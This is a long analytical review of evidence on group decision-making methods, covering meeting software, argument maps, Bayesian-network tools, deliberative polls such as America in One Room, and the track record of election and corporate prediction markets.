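Meetings usually have to reach a decision as well as produce ideas. Several reviews have pooled experiments that compared groups using software with groups that met without it. Poppy McLeod published an early meta-analysis in 1992. *A Meta-Analysis of Effectiveness, Efficiency, and Participant Satisfaction in Group Support Systems* (Dennis, Haley and Vandenberg, 1996) covered software in face-to-face decision-making. *Computer-Mediated Communication and Group Decision Making* (Boris Baltes and colleagues, 2002) compared groups that communicated by computer with groups that talked in person. *An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research* (Fjermestad, 2004) tallied the results of 145 experiments.

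| Review | Decisions with software | Time | Members' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLeod | Better | Longer | Less consensus and satisfaction |
| Dennis and colleagues | Better | Longer | No effect on satisfaction |
| Baltes and colleagues | Worse | Longer | Less satisfaction |
| Fjermestad | Better on balance | Longer | Less consensus |

On satisfaction, Fjermestad's summary contradicts itself, reporting first an improvement and then no difference. The reviews agree only that software makes meetings slower.

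Across all outcomes in Fjermestad's tally, "no difference" was the most common result, and only 29.2 per cent of comparisons favoured the software. A real but moderate benefit could produce these results, because an experiment with 15 groups on each side would detect a medium-sized benefit (d = 0.5) only about a quarter of the time. If the software had no effect, about 2.5 per cent of comparisons should significantly favour it. The results could also reflect large benefits in some settings and none in others, or a tendency to publish successes.

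Dennis and colleagues found that groups using meeting software made better decisions, while Baltes and colleagues found that they made worse ones, but the two reviews largely covered different situations. Many of the groups in Dennis and colleagues' 1996 review sat in one room and could talk as well as type. Baltes and colleagues examined what happens when the computer replaces conversation. Dennis and colleagues found that typing alone worked well for generating ideas, but that decisions were better when groups both typed and talked. Groups that matched the method to the task in this way made better decisions and had more ideas than groups that did not.

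Dennis and Wixom (2001), in *Investigating the Moderators of the Group Support Systems Use with Meta-Analysis*, compared tools that only help people exchange information with tools that also help them analyse a decision, for example by weighing options against criteria. Groups made better decisions with the second type, but produced about the same number of ideas with both. The hidden-profile experiments also suggest that exchanging information may not be enough, since people who have all the facts may still fail to combine them. Groups also made better decisions when a facilitator guided the process. Many companies that bought the software had to pay for a facilitator as well, which is one reason some later stopped using it.

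Dennis and colleagues reported that the software brought few benefits to small groups. Larger groups gained more, and Dennis and Wixom found that they were also happier with the process. This fits with production blocking, since in an hour each person can talk for 20 minutes in a group of three but only five minutes in a group of 12.

Time limits restrict typed discussions more than spoken ones because most people type much more slowly than they talk. Baltes and colleagues found that computer groups did worse when their time was limited. Groups that communicate over several days avoid this problem. When such groups worked on decisions, 46.4 per cent of the comparisons in Fjermestad's tally favoured the software, the highest figure he singled out. The figure was 39.6 per cent for groups generating ideas in a computerised meeting room. But Dennis and Wixom found that scattered "virtual" teams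 made worse decisions than teams using the software in the same room. These findings are compatible because Fjermestad compared the software with ordinary meetings, while Dennis and Wixom compared two ways of using the software.

The experiments may not test anonymity fairly. Anonymity removes the fear of evaluation, which Diehl and Stroebe found to be a smaller obstacle than waiting for a turn. But their participants were students working with their peers. The engineers who fell silent in front of Thiokol's managers had much more to lose, so anonymous typing might help more in a company than in a laboratory. But anonymity also keeps members from knowing whether a claim comes from the person who ran the test or from someone guessing.

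### Argument maps in the classroom

Argument maps structure analysis more than most meeting software does, because users have to say which claim each reason supports or attacks. The best evidence for them comes from teaching. At the University of Melbourne, Tim van Gelder and colleagues had students practise mapping arguments for a semester and reported gains of about 0.8 standard deviations on a test of critical thinking. This before-and-after gain includes whatever students would have learned anyway.

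*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018), by Simon Cullen, Judith Fan and colleagues, compared students who took a 12-week seminar with students who did not. The seminar students used software to map the arguments in passages from philosophy papers. They improved more on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, by 0.71 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). Markers who did not know who had taken the seminar also gave its students' essays higher grades. The researchers did not assign students to the seminar at random, and the weekly individual feedback might have helped them whatever they were practising. Still, the test questions did not involve drawing maps, so the students had learned something that carried over to a different task.

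This shows that practice with argument maps can make individuals reason better. A committee that uses a mapping program for one afternoon does not get that practice, and its difficulty may be that one member has not mentioned a crucial fact. Classroom gains are therefore weak evidence that maps would improve group decisions.

### Argument maps in groups

Introne (2009), in *Supporting Group Decisions by Mediating Deliberation to Improve Information Pooling*, tested maps on a hidden profile. Groups of five students had to solve a murder with three suspects by posting arguments on a shared map. The clues that everyone had seen pointed away from the real culprit, Eddie:

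| Weight of the clues | Eddie | Billy | Mickey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to everyone | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Known to one member | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 |

All twenty groups that Introne analysed used the same kind of map. For ten of them, a program also combined the arguments and the members' votes into a running verdict on each suspect. These groups could vote only on whether to accept the program's leading suspect. If they were not unanimous, they had to keep arguing.

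Introne then checked whether each group's decision followed from the clues it had mentioned. It did in six of the ten groups with the program and one of the ten without it. With so few groups, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, by an exact test that counts groups without a decision as failures. Some of the consistency was also built in, because a group could not choose a suspect whom the program ranked second.

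Consistency did not make the groups much better at identifying the culprit. Sixty per cent of groups with the program named the right person, compared with 50 per cent without it. Members of both kinds of group mentioned common clues more often than private ones, so the program had not got people to share what they were holding back. Seven of the ten groups without the program had bursts of activity in which most members worked together on a story that explained several clues. These bursts were largely absent from the groups with the program. Introne suspected that the program had made people weigh clues more evenly but had disrupted this shared storytelling, which seems to be another way of reaching the right answer.

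Some groups failed in ways that designers have to guard against. One group changed its entries at the end so that the program's result would match the decision it had already made. In another group, two people who disagreed cast 81 per cent of the votes and skewed the result. In a week-long pilot where people could contribute at any time, only two of eight groups reached a decision. Every group in the main experiment used a map, so the experiment did not test whether maps work better than ordinary discussion.

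Researchers came closer to that comparison in a study of supporters of a large political party who were proposing reforms to a national electoral law. Some used a traditional comment forum, and others used the Deliberatorium, a website where users add each proposal or argument to a shared map. The map users found their tool less intuitive but stayed about as active as the forum users. They also interacted more, referred less often to their own earlier arguments and were more respectful to each other. These are real advantages in a political debate, but they don't show that the proposals were better, and an electoral law has no correct answer to check them against.

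Anastasiou and De Liddo (2023), in *BCause*, tried to make an argument map as easy to use as a chat. They recruited 216 online workers, divided them into twelve discussions of 18 people, and tested each of four designs in three discussions. The simplest design looked like a messaging app. The second arranged posts as positions with arguments for and against. In the third, users also said how far they agreed with a position before they argued about it, and they rated how trustworthy and divisive it was. The fourth added direct replies.

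Participants then answered 20 questions about how absorbing the discussion had been and how well they had understood it. Their answers did not differ significantly between the designs. Anastasiou and De Liddo took this as reassurance that structure had not put people off, but a study this small could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Anastasiou and De Liddo also drew the network of who had responded to what. In the messaging design, participants had an average of 2.7 connections, and two of the three discussions split into unconnected groups. With the full set of features, the average was 4.3. They concluded that the new features reduced polarisation. But a map requires people to attach each argument to a position, so some of the extra connections come from the format. People can also be well connected and still hold opposite views. Participants did not have to make a decision,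 so the experiment could not show whether the designs would lead to better ones.

### A structured method that did beat its rival

IARPA, which had funded the forecasting tournaments, later ran a programme called CREATE to test whether structured group reasoning could improve intelligence reports. One of its four teams, at Monash University in Australia, built a platform called BARD. Its users work in a Delphi format to draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link causes to effects. The software then calculates how each piece of evidence changes the probabilities.

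Korb, Nyberg and colleagues tested it in *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020). They randomly assigned 256 people to work either in one of 25 teams using BARD or alone with ordinary office software, and gave them three problems over five weeks. The BARD teams scored higher on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the people working alone, and effects that large are rare in this field.

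The choice of comparator explains some of BARD's advantage. Groups of six to nine people using BARD were compared with individuals working without it, so the result combines the effects of the diagram, the Delphi rounds and the larger number of people. A fairer test would have compared the groups with the pooled answers of several people working alone. The Monash team also wrote the problems, which contained traps in probabilistic reasoning that Bayesian networks are good for avoiding. Even so, the diagrams themselves seem to help. In an earlier experiment by the same team, individuals who built networks did about 0.8 standard deviations better than individuals who didn't. Unlike most argument maps, BARD calculates the probabilities for its users, and people are bad at that calculation.

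### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies had been using a simpler method for decades. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Analysts draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. They mark whether each piece is consistent with each hypothesis, then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

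The logic is appealing, but a simple count of marks ignores how strong the evidence is. Imagine investigators who think that a factory fire is equally likely to have been an accident or sabotage:

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if accident | Chance of seeing it if sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm was off | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The owner was abroad | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| No trace of fuel or a device | 0.9 | 0.1 |

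Two items count against an accident and one counts against sabotage, so the tally favours sabotage. But if the three items are independent, the right calculation is to multiply the ratios: (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.9/0.1) = 4, which makes an accident four times as likely. Heuer told analysts to concentrate on evidence that separates the hypotheses and not to let the matrix decide for them, but that leaves the hardest step to their judgment.

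Paul Lehner and colleagues found in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008) that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias only among people without experience in intelligence analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) then randomly assigned 50 working analysts to use the method or not. The analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced their confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent.

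In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami asked analysts to judge how likely each of several hypotheses was, in a task where the correct probabilities could be calculated. Analysts who used the matrix were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no particular method. Many analysts in both groups gave probabilities that did not add up to 100 per cent. When the researchers adjusted each person's figures so that they did, then averaged them across people, the average error fell by 61 per cent.

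## Deliberative polls measured against control groups

Mandel and his colleagues could check their analysts' answers because the task had correct probabilities. Whether a country should admit fewer refugees or raise its minimum wage can't be settled by calculation, so organisers of deliberative polls measure how opinions change. They use a control group to estimate how much of the change came from the event.

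### From the first survey to the second

James Fishkin's procedure begins with an ordinary opinion survey of a random sample, taken before participants see any briefing material. The briefing lists specific proposals with arguments for and against each, and an advisory committee whose members hold opposing views checks it for accuracy and balance.

The organisers then bring the sample together, usually for a weekend, and randomly divide it into small groups. A trained moderator takes each group through the arguments on both sides without hinting at a personal opinion. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the experts answer in front of everyone. The groups never vote, even by a show of hands, and at the end participants privately answer the first survey again. They don't have to agree on a recommendation, whereas a citizens' jury of up to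 about two dozen people tries to reach a consensus.

The control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and attends no discussions. If support for a proposal rises by 12 points among participants and by 4 points in the control group, the estimated effect is 8 points. This estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the briefing and discussions. Organisers have since used the same design for polls on AI, according to CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's laboratory.

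### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters travelled to a hotel in Dallas for America in One Room, and all but three stayed to the end. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, had recruited them and a control group of 844 from a panel that represents the whole country. Over a long weekend, groups of about 13 discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Before and after the event, participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

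Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each of these, at least 15 per cent of Democrats had started at one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans at the other, and most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extremes. Here are the average ratings for six of them:

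| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
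| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The control group's answers hardly changed. Compared with that group, the parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals. The count includes rejoining a Pacific trade pact, where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour.

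These are large changes for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the US fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Support for the newborns' bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent among Democrats, who worried about the cost. But the parties seldom moved towards each other. Both turned against the bond. On refugees, both moved towards the Democrats' end of the scale, and the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further.

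The control group matters most for judging how much opinions changed among people who started at 0 or 10, because they could only move inwards and some would have done so on a second survey anyway. But on all 26 proposals, people at opposite ends moved closer together by significantly more than their counterparts in the control group.

Participants also rated their feelings towards each party on a "thermometer", where higher means warmer. Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6, while the control group's fell by 0.7, for an estimated effect of 13.8 points. Republicans' rating of Democrats rose by 14.9 points relative to the control group. The people with the most extreme opinions warmed most. Among ten Republicans who had given an extreme answer to at least 16 of the 26 questions, the rating rose from 5 to 29. However, a rating of 5 leaves plenty of room to rise, and this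 breakdown includes no figures for the control group.

Participants filled in the last survey just before leaving, after three days with the same small group and some media attention. Some may have given the answers they thought the organisers hoped for, and comparing them with a control group that stayed at home cannot rule this out. A stricter test would be to bring a second group to the hotel to discuss an unrelated topic.

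### Ten months and a year later

NORC surveyed both groups again in July 2020, then shortly before the presidential election and again after it. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combines each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July, ten months after the event, participants had moved much of the way back to their original positions, and their remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. Their warmer feelings towards the other party had faded similarly.

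In October 2020, however, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points in the control group and by 28.2 points among people who had deliberated in Dallas. Fishkin and colleagues attributed the difference to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and more often knew which party controlled each house of Congress.

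The awakening explains little of the difference in votes. If the votes Biden gained came from Trump, a 24-point larger lead means that Biden's vote share was about 12 points higher. Fishkin and colleagues estimated that the opinions people changed during the weekend raised their chance of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points. Among people with scores between 3 and 5, who began slightly left of centre, the increase was about 6 points. Attention to the campaign, confidence and knowledge helped to predict whether people intended to vote, but not whether they intended to vote for Biden.

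The two groups may have differed from the start. Fishkin and colleagues showed that the demographic and party differences between them stayed stable across surveys, which rules out uneven dropout as the cause but not differences that existed in 2019. They also used the control group to build a model that predicted votes from people's characteristics and their opinions before the event, including those of Biden and Trump. It predicted most participants' votes well but underestimated support for Biden among those who had scored between 3 and 5. This underestimate is better evidence of a real effect than the raw gap, but also suggests the effect was limited to part of the sample.

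The voting result needs replication. *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, by Siu, describes two follow-up surveys of more than 400 young people who deliberated in July 2024. Even if the effect is real, far more people would have to take part for it to change elections, which is why Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues have tested an automated version in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*.

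Fishkin answers the concern about fading opinions by arguing that a public consultation is meant to find out what people think when they have just studied an issue, so it does not matter if they later forget the arguments. That is a fair defence of using a deliberative poll to advise a government, but it does not support the larger hope that such events will make society more thoughtful. Fishkin and colleagues concede that this fading is a challenge to that hope.

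### When talking makes people more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had predicted nearly the opposite of what happened in Dallas. He expected group polarisation, which he attributed both to one-sided arguments and to people's wish to agree with those they identify with.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group tried to agree on a joint answer, and participants gave their own opinions privately before and after the discussion. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, which widened the gap between the two cities. Opinions within each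 group also became more alike.

Researchers who had helped to develop deliberative polling then looked for such distortions in 21 past polls, 11 of them American and the rest from Britain, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria. They had data on 372 small groups and 139 issues, giving 2,601 cases of a group discussing an issue. They put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and defined three distortions. Suppose a group's average starts at 0.6. If it ends at 0.7, the group has polarised by 0.1, because it has moved towards the nearer end of the scale. If the richer members started at 0.8, the same move also counts as 0.1 of domination, because it is towards their position. Homogenisation is a fall in the standard deviation of the members' opinions.

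| Distortion | Share of cases where it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5 per cent | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4 per cent | −0.022 |
| Domination by men, or by richer or better-educated members | 45 to 48 per cent | −0.015 to 0.008 |

Groups became slightly more alike on average, but they polarised in fewer than half of the cases and showed no general tendency to follow their advantaged members. Fixed opinions don't explain these results, since the average person's opinion on an issue moved by a fifth of the scale.

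These averages are reassuring, but they were not compared with control groups. Chance also makes the method look slightly better on polarisation, because a group whose first average is unusually far from the middle will tend to move back towards it on a second survey even without discussion. An average near zero could hide large harmful changes in some groups, although most changes were small.

The polls and the Colorado experiment differed in several ways at once:

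| Feature | Colorado | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in a group | People who mostly agree | A random mix |
| Information | What members bring with them | Balanced briefing and opposing experts |
| Task | Agree on a joint answer | Make up your own mind |
| Moderator | None | Trained to cover both sides |

Grouping like-minded people may not be enough to produce the effect, although it is the most obvious cause. Finnish researchers Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund put like-minded people into groups and gave only some of the groups a facilitator and rules for discussion. Opinions became more extreme in the groups that talked freely, but the rules prevented this in the others. The task probably matters too, since having to agree on an answer naturally brings members' views closer together.

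The two sides were also measuring different things. Assuming equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, average support in Dallas for protecting immigrants who came as children rose from 6.7 to 7.7. The parties moved closer together, but the sample as a whole moved further towards the end of the scale it already favoured, which Sunstein calls polarisation. A mixed group can therefore narrow a party divide while becoming more extreme. Lindell noted in a review of research on opinion change that people usually see moderation as a good outcome of deliberation and are suspicious of polarisation. But if the evidence favours one side, a well-informed group ought to move towards that side.

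### Reading, listening or talking

A weekend in small groups costs much more than a leaflet, so organisers need to know whether the conversation adds anything. Goodin and Niemeyer (*When Does Deliberation Begin?*, 2003) followed a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that jurors' attitudes changed more while they received information than during the formal discussion. They concluded that much of deliberation may happen inside people's heads.

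This was one jury, though, and it received the information before the discussion. If people have limited reason to change their minds, whichever phase comes first will seem to account for most of the change. Jurors may also have paid closer attention to the information because they knew they would have to discuss it.

The political scientist Cynthia Farrar and colleagues avoided the problem of order with an experiment inside a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether neighbouring towns should share tax revenue. Half started with the airport and half with taxes, so midway through the researchers could compare people who had discussed a topic with people who had only had the chance to read about it. Discussion clearly affected opinions about sharing taxes, which few people had thought about before, but only slightly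 affected opinions about the airport, a local controversy for years.

Fishkin and colleagues cite this poll and a later one in Tanzania as evidence that information alone changes few opinions. This conflicts less with the Australian result than it seems to, because the jurors' information phase was a guided part of the event, whereas people who receive a briefing at home may hardly look at it. The New Haven comparison also measures only the combined effect of everything that happened on site, so it cannot separate the effect of talking to fellow citizens from that of questioning experts.

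If small-group talk turns out to be unnecessary, there is a case for dropping it. *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, warns that members of a small group lose their independence, so one flawed argument can spread to all of them. The post suggests that Fishkin may insist on small groups because he needs to show that opinions change significantly. The 21 polls offer little support for the fear of groupthink, but they don't rule out shared mistakes. If a briefing contains an error, every group may move in the same wrong direction without becoming more uniform or extreme.

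Transcripts may help show what persuades people. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that changes of opinion after deliberation were correlated with people taking up well-reasoned arguments. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the arguments caused the changes, and people tend to find an argument well reasoned when they are already inclined to accept it. A direct test would randomly assign people to receive the briefing alone, the briefing with experts, the briefing with small groups, or all three.

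### Are the new opinions better?

A control group can show that a deliberative poll changed opinions, but not that it improved them. Defenders of the polls usually say that people move closer to what they would think with unlimited time and information. Nobody can observe those ideal opinions, so researchers look for signs of them, such as gains in knowledge. Knowledge is a useful sign, but people can learn a dozen facts about immigration and still weigh them badly.

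In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer proposes a different measure, the extent to which citizens reason together. Participants rate both the considerations that bear on an issue and the policies on offer. The more two people agree about the considerations, the more they should agree about the policies. If this relationship strengthens during an event, participants' policy choices have become more consistent with their reasons. The test doesn't require a correct answer or reward agreement for its own sake, but a group that reasons consistently from false beliefs could still score highly.

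Another objection is that participants select themselves. Organisers invite a random sample, but people decide whether to give up a weekend, and those with little interest in politics are the most likely to refuse. Organisers try to reduce the problem by paying people, covering their travel and following up with those who hesitate. They can also compare participants' answers on the first survey with those of people who did not take part. In America in One Room, the two groups did not differ significantly on five of seven questions of general political knowledge, and they had almost the same opinion of people who strongly disagreed with them. This makes it less likely that the participants were unusually open-minded, but it cannot rule out unmeasured differences. The best remedy is to recruit only people who are willing to come and then assign the places by lot.

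Organisers also choose the proposals and arguments, which gives them much power over the result. As evidence of balance, Fishkin and colleagues point to the advisory committee and to participants' ratings, in which more than 90 per cent strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Opinions in Dallas moved left on four of the five topics and right on the economy, so the event was not pushing people in the same direction on every topic. But each topic had its own material, and briefings slanted in different directions would produce the same pattern. Organisers could test how much the results depend on the briefing by having two committees with different members write rival versions for the same poll, then comparing the people who read each one.

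### Wind power in Texas

Participants in most deliberative polls do not decide anything. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* observes that they do not vote at the end because no political authority is waiting for their judgment. Fishkin and his colleagues often cite Texas in response to this complaint.

Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls of their customers, after the state told them to consult the public about future power supplies. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. Members of the state's utility commission took part in the events and answered questions. Companies then added wind power to their plans, and in 1999 the legislature required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity within ten years. By 2006, Texas had more wind power than any other state.

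The evidence for the polls' influence gets weaker at each step. The evidence that they changed participants' opinions is fairly good, because similar shifts occurred in one company's poll after another. An effect on the companies' plans is plausible, since the companies had to take customers' views into account and the regulators had heard those views in person. The evidence that the polls led to the law and the wind boom is mostly that both came afterwards. Texas also had strong winds, plenty of open land, a federal tax credit and a governor, George W. Bush, who favoured wind power. Several other states passed similar requirements in the late 1990s without holding deliberative polls.

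Saying in a survey that you would pay more is also easier than paying. When American utilities have offered green power at a higher price, usually only a few per cent of customers have signed up. The participants may still have been sincere, because someone can be happy to pay a surcharge that everyone pays but unwilling to pay it alone. The polls probably made it easier for regulators and politicians to support wind power, by showing that customers would accept the cost. Nobody has shown how much less wind power Texas would have built without the polls.

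## The record of prediction markets in companies, governments and public exchanges

Like the Texas polls, most prediction markets in regular use have run without a control group, but anyone can compare their prices with what happened and with other forecasts of the same events.

### Iowa's prices and the polls

The Iowa Electronic Markets, where each trader can invest up to $500, are known for beating about three in four polls over five presidential elections. In *Prediction market accuracy in the long run*, Berg, Nelson and Rietz also found that the market significantly outperformed the polls in every one of those elections when forecasting more than 100 days ahead. But raw polls are easy to beat that far ahead, because early leads usually shrink and polls taken months before an election tend to understate support for the party in office.

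Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, therefore turned the polls into forecasts before comparing them with prices. They collected nearly all the national polls since 1952. For each of the last 200 days of a campaign, they fitted a line linking the polls on that day to the eventual result:

V − 50 = α + β(P − 50)

Here P is the governing party's percentage in the latest polls and V is its percentage of the vote, both leaving out third parties. The slope β rises from just under 0.4 at the start to about 0.8 at the end. If β is 0.4 and α is zero, a party with 60 per cent in the polls should expect 54 per cent of the vote. For each election, Erikson and Wlezien used only data from earlier ones, so a trader at the time could have made the same calculation. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

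| Election | Market price | Raw polls | Forecast from polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.93 | 5.55 | 2.86 |
| 1992 | 5.68 | 7.06 | 4.21 |
| 1996 | 1.01 | 5.32 | 1.76 |
| 2000 | 0.84 | 3.08 | 1.16 |
| 2004 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.79 |
| All | 2.41 | 4.46 | 2.13 |

The poll-based forecasts were closer to the result than the market price on 55 per cent of days. Averaging a week of forecasts raised that share to 63 per cent and cut their error to 1.7 points. The market did worst against these forecasts early in the campaign, the same period in which Berg and colleagues had found that it beat raw polls.

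Iowa also ran markets that paid $1 if a candidate won the popular vote. Probabilities calculated from the polls were closer to the outcome than market prices on 87 per cent of days. More than 90 days before the election, prices stayed near 50–50 even when the polls clearly favoured one candidate. This is limited evidence for the polls, because it covers only four elections and the candidate ahead in the polls usually won, which gives the more confident forecast a better score.

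Markets have been more accurate than polls in some later elections and less accurate in others. In 2008, poll-based forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight were slightly more accurate than raw prices on the betting exchange Intrade, but prices corrected for their known biases were more accurate than the forecasts. In 2020, according to *How Prediction Markets Beat Polls* on the blog Arpitrage, states where FiveThirtyEight gave the Democrats a 74 per cent chance were really toss-ups, and bettors had priced them more accurately. Bettors seem to have given the Democrats lower chances because polls had overstated their support before. *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022) suggests that bettors may have made the same adjustment in the 2022 midterms, when it was a mistake. It also lists bad luck as a possible explanation for the markets' poor performance that year, since one election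 is one data point.

Markets may be most useful where nobody publishes anything like a poll, as is the case for many questions companies have. *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012) found that betting prices predicted presidential elections far better before opinion polling existed than afterwards.

### Google, Ford and Koch

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) is the main study of company markets. Bo Cowgill had helped start Google's market while working there. The 2013 draft identifies one of the firms studied as Koch Industries, a maker of basic materials, but the version published in 2015 leaves that firm anonymous.

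Google let all its employees bet on company goals, such as the number of Gmail users at the end of the quarter, and 1,465 of them did. Ford invited staff with relevant knowledge to forecast weekly car sales and to predict which new features focus groups would like. Koch picked 58 employees to bet on the economy, commodity prices and politics. Participants competed for small prizes or only for prestige.

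| Firm and topic | Expert forecast used for comparison | Market's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales | Official company forecast | 26 per cent lower |
| Google, demand for products | Ranges set by a product manager | 27 per cent lower |
| Koch, economic figures | Ranges set by an expert | 8 per cent lower |
| Koch, economic figures | Midpoint set by an expert | 9 per cent lower |

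Ford's forecast was the strongest benchmark, because the company uses it to plan production. But the comparison covers only six vehicle models over 13 weeks, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The results for Google and Koch are statistically stronger, but their benchmarks were weaker. The experts who set them were only trying to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, and may not have put much effort into it.

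Google's traders were too optimistic about the company, especially about whether projects would finish on time. The day after Google's shares rose by 2 per cent, the prices of good outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual. New employees were among the most optimistic traders, as were people betting on their own projects and their friends. Programmers and staff at headquarters tended to bet against this optimism and profited. At Ford, traders overpriced features that had only lukewarm support among their colleagues, while Koch's prices showed almost no bias.

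Google's traders also influenced one another. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found strong correlations between the bets of people who sat within a few feet of each other. A thousand traders in shared offices therefore provide far less information than a thousand independent ones.

The biases in Google's market and Ford's sales market had disappeared by the end of the study. Experienced traders bet against these biases, and people who lost tended to stop trading. Ford's feature market, the least accurate of the group, had only about two weeks of usable data, so nobody knows whether it would have improved too.

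### Why most company markets closed

More than two dozen large organisations have tried prediction markets, including Microsoft, Intel and Siemens, and most used them only briefly. The forecasters Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) reviewed this history for the lending company Upstart in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, and advised the company not to start a market. They were much more confident that these markets fail to catch on than about why. They noted that Hewlett-Packard's market apparently ended with its academic partnership, and that Google's ended after its main advocates left.

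A prediction market with few traders can work if the company running it takes it seriously. Companies can recruit traders only from their staff, while a public exchange can attract skilled bettors from anywhere. Koch's market had just 57 active traders, but it ran for almost five years and was the best calibrated of the three. Koch chose its traders for their expertise, and nearly everyone it invited took part. It also used Hanson's automated market maker. In a randomised test, Atanasov and colleagues found that this market maker helped most when there were few traders.

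Both of Google's prediction markets struggled to get staff time. Dan Schwarz, who started the second in 2020, wrote, bet on and settled more than a thousand questions while doing another job. He recalls in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that none of his three managers let him spend a day a week on the market, although company policy allowed it. The first market had attracted about a fifth of all employees, but its creators had designed it to become a public product. When their lobbying in Washington failed to clear the legal obstacles, they could no longer get engineers for it, and it closed in 2011.

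Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may have wanted to avoid blame, but they may also have had better reasons, such as already knowing about the problem and worrying about morale, or fearing that the market price would give employees inside information about the company's shares. At Waymo, the self-driving car company, a vice-president told Schwarz that his forecasts would help spread safety figures across divisions, which the vice-president's division was trying to prevent.

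In other cases, the market price didn't inform any decision. Schwarz offered to improve the forecasts that Google uses to buy computers and land for data centres. Most managers accepted that the market would be more accurate, but they cared more about being able to explain and adjust the figures. The existing process also decided which parts of the company got scarce capacity. In 2022, Schwarz ran a contest to forecast when Google would add language models to products such as Gmail. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he realised that executives would rather have known what Microsoft and OpenAI were about to do.

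Companies have occasionally acted on market prices. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to fill a particular senior executive job, and employees were betting heavily that it would fail again. After one of its leaders joked about the bets to the whole company, management changed its plans for the job and filled it that quarter. Ford said it had dropped an in-car vacuum cleaner and a bicycle carrier because of trading in its feature market. Google's second market still had paid staff in August 2024, and Anthropic had started its own by then.

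### Betting on the Middle East

In July 2003, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson had helped design. Traders were to bet on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. Two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it as betting on terrorism, pointing to examples on its website such as the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Critics also feared that terrorists would profit from their own attacks. *The Iowa political futures market*, a blog post by Levine from the time, called the idea "grisly" and gave the Iowa market's success as one of the reasons for it.

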